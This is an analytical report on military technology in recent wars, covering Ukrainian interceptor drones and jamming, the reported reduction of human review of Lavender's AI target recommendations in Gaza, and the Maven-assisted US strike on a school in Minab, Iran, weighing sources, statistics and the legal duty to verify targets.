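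The same article describes how a crew from the 127th Brigade in Kharkiv develops interceptors with a local company. The soldiers fly new versions in combat and tell the engineers what went wrong. If a drone misses, they try to land it so they can study its weaknesses and reuse it. One pilot put the price of an interceptor at about $2,200, compared with about $2 million for a Patriot missile.

Ukraine claimed that its interceptors shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, less than two years after Dronopad began (*Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By comparison, the American urgent projects that GAO audited in 2012 took a median of 13 months just to deliver the first item.

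The 33,000 is an official count of drones of all types. Most were probably small reconnaissance and attack drones near the front, since even in October 2026 Russia launched only 6,473 Shahed-family drones. In the spring, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said interceptor flights and successful interceptions had both nearly doubled in a month, according to United24 Media. If so, the success rate per flight hardly changed, and the growth came from more flights.

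The share of Shaheds shot down is a better measure of whether Ukraine's cities are safer, but it reflects all air defenses, including fighter aircraft, missiles, guns and jamming. That share was already high before interceptor drones spread. Ukraine shot down 1,055 of the 1,133 attack drones launched from May to July 2024, or 93 percent, according to figures in RBC-Ukraine (2024).

Ukraine's interception rate was 75 percent in October 2026, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Its stated goal is to intercept at least 95 percent of missiles and drones, as Allison reported in March.

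Ukraine still stopped slower drones almost as well in late 2026 as in 2024, so it would be wrong to conclude that interceptors failed. Russia launched about 17 times as many Shahed-type drones in October 2026 as in an average month of summer 2024, and by then many had jet engines. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* reports that Ukraine stopped 1,662 of 1,824 slower drones, or 91 percent, in the first ten days of November. Ukraine faced more slow drones in those ten days than in three months of 2024, though the newer count probably includes cheap decoys.

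Jet drones are harder to intercept. Crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptors, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Official results have nevertheless improved quickly since the September figure reported in Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026). The table also includes late-November data from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

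| Period in 2026 | Jet drones shot down | Slower drones shot down or jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | 55 percent | Not given |
| October | 66 percent | 89 percent |
| November 1–10 | 83 percent | 91 percent |
| November 22–28 | 77 percent | 91 percent |

Nobody outside the Ukrainian military can say how much of this improvement came from interceptors. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that Ukraine had reorganized its defenses around them, but acknowledges that Ukraine has not explained the change. According to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, however, the General Staff in October credited F-16, Mirage and MiG-29 fighters with a key role against jet drones and said that troops were still testing new Ukrainian interceptors, some of which had already shot down dozens.

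AI has accounted for few interceptions so far. The maker SkyFall told reporters in 2026 that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted hits on Shaheds since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions overall. *One click from operator*, in Euromaidan Press, reports official claims that a newer interceptor automates 95 percent of the engagement, from launch to impact, and went from prototype to combat in less than a year. Such automation might ease a shortage of trained pilots, which SkyFall's staff described as a bigger constraint than production. But human pilots made most of the interceptions that Ukraine cites as proof of the concept. Bad weather also remains a problem. According to Unmanned Airspace, the defense ministry has asked makers for terminal guidance that works in such conditions and for jet-powered interceptors.

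Interceptors were a good candidate for early fielding for several reasons. Existing defenses were either scarce or too expensive to use against hundreds of cheap drones a night. An interceptor that misses leaves the city no worse off than if nobody had launched it, as long as the crew didn't pass up a better weapon, and gunners farther along the route can still try to shoot the drone down. The crew also learns almost immediately whether the interceptor worked. Most of these advantages don't apply to a strike drone flying toward a car in a village.

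### Jamming and drones from abroad

Russian jamming has also defeated equipment developed in countries at peace, such as the American Puma drones. Molloy's study shows how even an accurate test on a home range could mislead a buyer. In 2023 FPV control links worked mainly on two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and both sides had to build jammers and radios to match. A careful 2023 trial against jamming on the two usual bands would have been a poor guide to performance in 2025. It would have been more useful for a buyer to learn how long a soldier needs to change the radio, and whether the maker allows it.

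Ukrainian weapons lose effectiveness in the same way. The success rate of the FP-1, a long-range drone made by the Ukrainian company Fire Point, may be recovering after a "long and steep decline", according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. RUSI, a British defense institute, reported from interviews with Ukrainian officers that only about 10 percent of strike drones reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Although RUSI's study is an outside one, the figure relies on the officers' estimates, and it depends as much on Russian air defenses as on the drones.

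Foreign-made drones can also work well in Ukraine. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornets in three months of 2026, most of them with AI guidance developed by their maker, Perennial Autonomy. Horowitz and colleagues put the Hornet's production cost at under $10,000. The launch figure doesn't show how often the drones hit their targets, but an army short of money would be unlikely to keep using a drone on that scale if it seldom worked.

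After six months with cheap FPV drones, Jajcay advised NATO armies against buying them. He recommended well-supplied mortars first and, for the rare precision strike, more expensive munitions such as the American Switchblade, which he considered more precise and harder to jam. He gave no combat figures for the Switchblade, so his advice rests on his experience with FPV drones. Justin Bronk of RUSI also warned Western armies against depending heavily on drones because of the problems Ukraine has had with them, according to Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*.

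## How human review of AI target recommendations was reportedly reduced in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly shortened human review before strikes in Gaza because software was proposing targets faster than analysts could examine them. Most of the detail comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the software during the war. The Israeli military rejects their main claims.

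### From surveillance data to a strike

The officers described three programs. Lavender rates people. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people already chosen as targets and alerts an officer when they enter a particular place, often the family home.

Lavender uses surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

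The scoring probably relies on positive-unlabeled learning, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024). The developers label the people they already believe to be militants and leave everyone else unlabeled. The software finds characteristics that these people share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Because the training data includes no confirmed civilians, the developers have to check marked people by hand to learn how many the software has marked wrongly.

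Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, gave examples of such characteristics in a 2021 book. They included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Washington Post that it used similar factors, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some of these factors became much weaker evidence once the war began. A new address, for example, could mean that someone had obeyed the military's October 13, 2023 order for more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes.

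Officers chose a cut-off score, and everyone above it became a potential target. Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. After an officer had checked a name, colleagues could enter it into "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when the person was at home. The targeting officer then marked the house for bombing, usually at night. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?" but could not confirm further technical details.

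Less is known about the Gospel. Its reported targets include tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are large civilian buildings that the military attacks for their psychological effect. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 fighting "the machine" produced 100 in one day, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). He was counting proposed targets, not strikes. According to the Jerusalem Post, estimates from programs such as Lavender fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query, so the two systems may be less separate than the officers' description suggests.

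### How the check changed

Before the war, officers had to "incriminate" a person before the air force could kill him at home. They cross-checked evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas, found his address and phone, and confirmed in real time that he was at home. The army reserved these attacks for senior commanders because the strikes often killed the man's family too. Analysts could do this work properly for a list of a few dozen names.

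Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on October 7, 2023. The officers said the army then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target of this kind. This added tens of thousands of people to the list, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked. The army turned to Lavender to supply the names, though analysts had previously used it only as an aid.

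At first, officers checked the software's selections for mistakes. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that about 90 percent had been marked correctly. The army then approved the lists for general use. From that point, the officers said, they had to treat a marked name more or less as an order and did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen the person.

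For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

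This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. The software also marked police officers, civil defense workers, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

A separate check on expected civilian deaths remained, and B. said permission to bomb depended on it. But two officers said the army set a fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior operative instead of weighing each strike. According to B., the army lowered the limit from 15 to five after the first week, then raised it again because the lower limit made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was home.

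It was also difficult to know how many civilians were nearby. The military showed journalists a system that tracked phones to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Human Rights Watch later found what looked like data from this system on a public military website. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them. Phone tracking can make a block look empty when its residents have no electricity to charge their phones.

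Some of the officers defended the reduced review. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another officer said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that in war one accepts the software's margin of error. B.'s argument is fair in principle, since angry and exhausted people also make mistakes. But judging it requires knowing how often human analysts picked the wrong person before the war, and neither side has published that figure.

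The army was partly responsible for the shortage of time. B. said commanders shouted for more targets, and that on days when no one scored high enough, officers attacked people with lower scores. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, called these "human decisions" in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Commanders also decided to try to attack tens of thousands of people at home, which the software made possible.

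### What the sample could show

The calculations below use the officers' figures and some invented ones, and they are only illustrations.

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so 50 officers could finish in a little over four hours. At half an hour each, the same names would take 18,500 hours, or about a month for 50 officers working 12 hours a day.

The officers' 90 percent figure measures precision, the share of people marked as militants who were militants. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would not have been militants.

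A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate the list's accuracy fairly well. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 times the square root of (0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 87 and 93 percent. On a list of 37,000, roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people would then be wrongly marked.

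However, the result applies only to the cut-off that officers were using when they drew the sample. Militants are a small minority in Gaza, so a slightly lower cut-off can add many civilians. With 3,700 mistakes, the software would wrongly mark about one in 600 non-militants. If a lower cut-off raised that rate to one in 100, it would wrongly mark almost 23,000 people.

The table shows a milder hypothetical case, in which a high cut-off marks 20,000 people with 90 percent precision and the army then lowers the cut-off to reach 37,000. Only 60 percent of the added people are militants, because they resemble known militants less closely.

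| Group | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high cut-off | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90 percent |
| Added by lowering it | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60 percent |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76 percent |

An officer who ran out of names and lowered the cut-off would be attacking people from the second row, where four in ten people in this example are not militants. B. said the 37,000 was a peak and that the total changed constantly with the cut-off. He also said a broader definition of a Hamas operative added police officers and civil defense staff. Nobody has reported which cut-off the sample came from, so the 3,700 could be too low for the full list.

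The 90 percent accuracy figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Abraham reports that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants, but he also describes the other 10 percent as people outside its military wing, which implies a narrower test. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If 30 of the 270 people judged correct in a sample of 300 were civilian employees, 80 percent of the sample would be militants.

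The sample also tested only the software, while an operational test would have covered the people who used it as well. An army could add the names of known civilians to the list and count how many the reviewers caught, just as the Global Hawk testers transmitted known signals. A reviewer who checked only for a male voice would approve every civilian man as a target.

Conditions also changed after the sample was taken, as people kept moving and sharing phones. Brigadier General Yael Grossman, who commands an Israeli military technology unit, told a conference in February 2024 that "friction creates data" and that this was helping the army develop its systems faster. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use, so more strikes did not necessarily make it more accurate.

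### The Israeli military's account

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied in writing to questions from the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. The IDF said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

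In its reply, the IDF also said that officers assess each target individually for military advantage and expected civilian harm, and that most of the munitions used were precision-guided. It said Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, including in homes and hospitals. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

IDF (2024), a longer statement that the military last updated in October 2026, sets out the chain of approval. The software suggests something to investigate, and an analyst examines the suggestion, its sources and any other relevant information. An authorized intelligence officer must approve any target the analyst identifies. An operational commander, who is not one of the intelligence officers, then considers legal and humanitarian advice and decides whether to strike. The IDF's rules do not allow technology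 to identify a target in place of a person, and they forbid analysts to rely on Lavender or the Gospel alone, however accurate the tools are.

The IDF argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less likely to make mistakes. According to Ynetnews, it told the Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". This could be true if they are used as the IDF describes, because software that gathers scattered intercepts in one place can shorten a review without making it less careful, as long as the analyst still reads the intercepts.

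The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or another tool that uses the same technology. If it was another tool, Lavender may be only a database, as the IDF says, but the IDF was still using software to estimate who was a militant.

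UPI (2024) questioned the distinction between a database and a list of targets. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. The IDF responds that an analyst must first confirm that the person is a member. The dispute is therefore about how carefully analysts confirmed membership.

### How far the two accounts agree

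Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts. It noted that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Both sides also agree that people approved the strikes and that Lavender combines intelligence about suspected militants. Human Rights Watch, a strong critic of the tools, says they are not autonomous weapons, because a human separately decides on each attack and carries it out.

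Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks of intense bombing. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the directives. But the officers said the army itself had approved the shortcut. Since a 20-second check for a male voice is plainly not the independent examination that the IDF says its rules require, one side must be wrong about what the army allowed.

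The officers had first-hand knowledge, and some described their own conduct in unflattering terms, which makes it less likely that they invented their accounts. But outsiders cannot question them or inspect Lavender. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's reporting is not separate confirmation.

Support for individual claims also varies. The 37,000 figure comes from four officers, and the limits of 15 or 20 civilians come from two. Several officers described the male-only check, but the 20-second figure is B.'s estimate of the time he spent on each target. Later accounts have made it sound more general. +972's follow-up attributed it to "intelligence officers", and by 2026 the computer scientist Rainer Rehak was calling 20 seconds the maximum for each target.

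The officers also disagree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists for general use about two weeks into the war. If E. is right, the campaign was winding down when the approval came, and far fewer than 37,000 names would have gone through the 20-second check before a strike. Another officer said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the list of people tracked to their homes grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The two may have served in different units, but their accounts imply very different numbers of deaths.

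Later investigations support parts of this account with a wider range of sources. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7 that gave mid-ranking officers more freedom to strike. Officers could endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike, the same upper limit that +972 reported. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets. According to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

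In a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, a former senior military official said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from analysts or from AI. Two former senior officers said an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misunderstood key slang. If these accounts are correct, a commander might mistake an unchecked score for an analyst's conclusion. The commander's approval, which the IDF emphasizes, would then add little protection against earlier errors.

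More testimony has since appeared in *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026. It uses soldiers' accounts of the army's secret methods. Abraham also wrote the original investigation, so the film is not a fully independent source.

In a company slide, Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms supplier, credited the army's digital command system, Tzayad, with detecting 850,000 "real-time intel targets" on all fronts between October 7, 2023, and the end of 2025, or about 1,000 a day, and cited more than 46,000 real-time strikes. Some critics concluded that Israel might have targeted half of Gaza's population and infrastructure. Elbit later said the 850,000 figure reflected processed operational data rather than actual enemy targets or strikes. Even *850,000 Marked*, published by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed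 News, reports this clarification. Tzayad is also a different system from Lavender. The slide does show pressure for speed, since Elbit boasted of cutting strike coordination time from as much as 50 minutes to as little as one.

### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that he is.

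A high average precision does not satisfy that duty, because the law requires a judgment about each person. No treaty specifies how certain an attacker must be, and commanders have always acted on imperfect intelligence. But an officer who knows that one in ten names is wrong, and does not look at the evidence for each name, cannot tell which cases are doubtful. One of the officers told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically."

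Attackers also have to verify a target before weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, a peer-reviewed legal article, argues that they must exhaust their precautions before and during that assessment. A limit of 15 civilian deaths is based on the assumption that the strike will kill a militant. If the target is actually a civil defense worker using a militant's old phone, the strike has no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

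Legal experts differ mainly in how firmly they condemn what the officers described. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that if Israeli forces acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny, as the press had reported, and civilians were harmed, they would be violating the laws of war and could be committing war crimes. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague who published a paper on Lavender with Rehak in June 2026, was firmer. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, she said the duties to verify targets and prevent civilian harm "were clearly not met". The paper relies on investigative reporting based largely on anonymous sources, so its conclusion depends on the accuracy of the officers' accounts. Woodcock described secrecy as a central difficulty of such research.

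The best legal defense of the reduced review would be that a fuller check was not feasible during a war. Woodcock explained in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026) that "feasible precautions" is an open standard that commanders interpret using their own judgment, which AI can influence. One danger is that commanders come to regard whatever review is fast enough to match the software's output as the most that is feasible.

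The officers' accounts weaken the defense. They had made fuller checks in the first two weeks, when the shock of October 7 was greatest. A junior militant asleep at home at night was seldom an immediate threat, unlike a rocket crew preparing to fire. Above all, the army needed to verify only the people it was about to attack. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets of all kinds between October 7 and mid-December 2023. That is about 320 a day. Even if every target had been a person on Lavender's list, reviewing each for half an hour would have taken about 160 hours a day, the work of 14 analysts on 12-hour shifts. The pace was probably higher in the first weeks, and half an hour may not be enough to establish that someone is a militant, but this is still a small team for an army that could bomb hundreds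 of targets a day.

*The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting* (Andersin, 2025) also examines the duty to verify. According to a summary by Altiorem, the article suggests that compliance requires slower decisions, thorough human review, commanders who understand the technology, and more representative training data. The Israeli army would have found slower decisions the hardest of these to accept in October 2023, since the officers said it had adopted the lists to attack more people faster.

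## Target checking at speed in the 2026 Iran war

American planners also ran short of time to check targets before the war with Iran. Negotiations collapsed in late February 2026, and the Trump administration ordered an opening air assault. On February 28 American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, including an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The military had prepared the assault with the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets. Critics quickly blamed AI for the strike on the school, but most of the evidence points to an older error in the military's records that neither the software nor its users detected.

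### What Maven does

Maven, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract, puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into one program. It uses more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026.

The software classifies what it detects, proposes targets, ranks them and suggests which weapons to use. Staff then plan the strike by clicking and dragging (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They can finish in minutes work that used to take hours or days.

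Maven also contains Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, and accounts differ on what it does. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarizes documents. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If Military Times is right, Claude has more influence on the decision to strike, because a hurried lawyer may find it easier to approve a finished argument than to look for reasons against it.

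Reports often put Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they are at least two years older than the war and may not describe the current software. They also do little to explain Minab, where the site's military label came from an old database record, not from software misreading a picture.

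### How many of the targets came from AI

Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces hit close to that number of targets, so the article may have merged two figures.

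Producing coordinates is also different from finding a target. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was probably a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. Central Command keeps a list of such sites that the military has built up over decades. Maven could have ranked hundreds of them and calculated their coordinates without discovering any.

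On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its inquiry into the strike.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stands on land that once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the school from the rest of the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. Builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, according to Bloomberg. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and it also had its own website.

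In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO had already reported long-standing deficiencies. The problem also affected Syria, where some target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

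Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The IRGC navy's sites were a high priority because that force can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

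Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposal. According to The New Indian Express, officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout.

Adding reviewers helps only if they have different evidence. If five people work independently and each has a 50 percent chance of catching a wrong label, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time. But if they all trust the same database entry and the same old picture, the later reviews add almost nothing.

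The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. An image that old would date from about 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already showed the football pitch. The image may have been older than reported, or the reviewers may have failed to recognize what it showed. A newer image would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

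Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school in the first hours of the war. Families were hurrying there to take their children home, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Sources disagree about how many people died:

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157, including 123 children |
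| Separate UN communication, July 2026 | At least 168 |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN, March 2026 | At least 175 |

The prosecutor's figure appears in Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives both UN figures and explains that the July communication cited information received, not a final count. The mission's 157 is therefore the better UN figure, and it is close to the prosecutor's.

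### What the Pentagon has admitted

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible for the school strike, but President Trump at first blamed Iran. On March 5 Reuters revealed that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev.

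Cooper also told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. That describes the school poorly, because it had its own walls and entrances, although an IRGC naval installation was less than 100 yards away. The UN mission concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles worked properly and the error was in choosing the target. The finding does not establish that anyone involved knew the building was a school.

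The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in another strike that day, on the city of Lamerd. It said the failure to verify the Minab target "went beyond negligence". EconoTimes quotes the mission as finding the crime of attacking a civilian object, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding. Its investigators wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply, so they had to judge the American checks largely from outside. Central Command denies carrying out any strike in or near Lamerd that day, according to Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026).

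The Pentagon has not released its own findings, which would settle much of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike. By September the inquiry had been effectively complete for several months, according to Bloomberg's sources, though a Pentagon spokesperson said it was still under way. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered an October report that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections.

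On November 22, after the elections, the Russian site 72news.ru, summarizing an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been officially named. Democrats have signaled that they will investigate the handling of the war when they take control of both houses of Congress next year, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

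### Human error or too much trust in software

Albergotti's sources gave the first detailed explanation, less than three weeks after the strike. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyze satellite photographs for target lists, saying they had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers also check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for image-comparison software to look for changes, but a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to ask.

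Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have found the school. That is plausible, but it does not show how the military actually used its software. It also does not rule out that Maven was partly at fault, since Maven can catch such errors only if someone has set it up to look for them.

Bloomberg's account came six months later and drew on more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials. They too blamed the outdated record, but also cited the rushed schedule, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but Bloomberg could not establish why.

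Palantir told Bloomberg that checking the intelligence fed into Maven was not its job, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir could therefore be right about its contract even if the officers relied on Maven for a check it did not perform.

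Commanders have stressed that people make the decisions. Cooper said AI helped staff process vast amounts of information while humans decided what to strike and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. No published account contradicts them. But human approval is only useful if the reviewer has enough time and information to reject a target, as the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets in Gaza showed. How long the Minab reviews took is not public.

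The officials' accounts of the outdated record are fairly convincing because several news organizations reported it and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. The claim about overreliance has less support. It comes from anonymous officials describing "some" of their colleagues, who might not have checked any more carefully without Maven.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon had specialists who looked for risks to civilians and suggested precautions. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist, was a senior adviser in this program about a year before the strike, according to ProPublica. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Military Times, citing Politico, dates these cuts to February 2026, the month the war began.

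No specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The rules did not require a specialist's review, so even a full team might not have seen the file. But a specialist would have been looking for nearby civilians and so would have had a reason to search for schools, while the other reviewers were mainly confirming a military target.

A larger team could also have done much more checking in the time available. Suppose that checking a recent satellite image and searching public listings takes ten minutes per target. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or two weeks of 12-hour shifts for one person and a day and a half for ten people. Ten minutes is only an assumption, and some sites would take far longer, but a quick search might well have been enough for a school with its own website.

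Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut its civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work.

### Whether haste was the cause

The military hit so many sites at once because it wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond. Iran still responded, and a day into the war one of its drones killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. A slower assault might have given Iran time to launch more such attacks.

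However, this argument supports launching many missiles at once, not checking their targets quickly. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from reacting to an attack. The United States chose when to start the war, and a naval base on a target list compiled over decades could have been struck a week later. Analysts could have rechecked such sites long before the order to attack.

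Haste probably removed the last good chance to catch the mistake at Minab, because staff had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. But the building had passed earlier reviews without a correction, so extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at new evidence. American targeting doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab target.

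The skills needed for such checks had also declined. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He could barely find people for the jobs in 2017, well before Hegseth's cuts.

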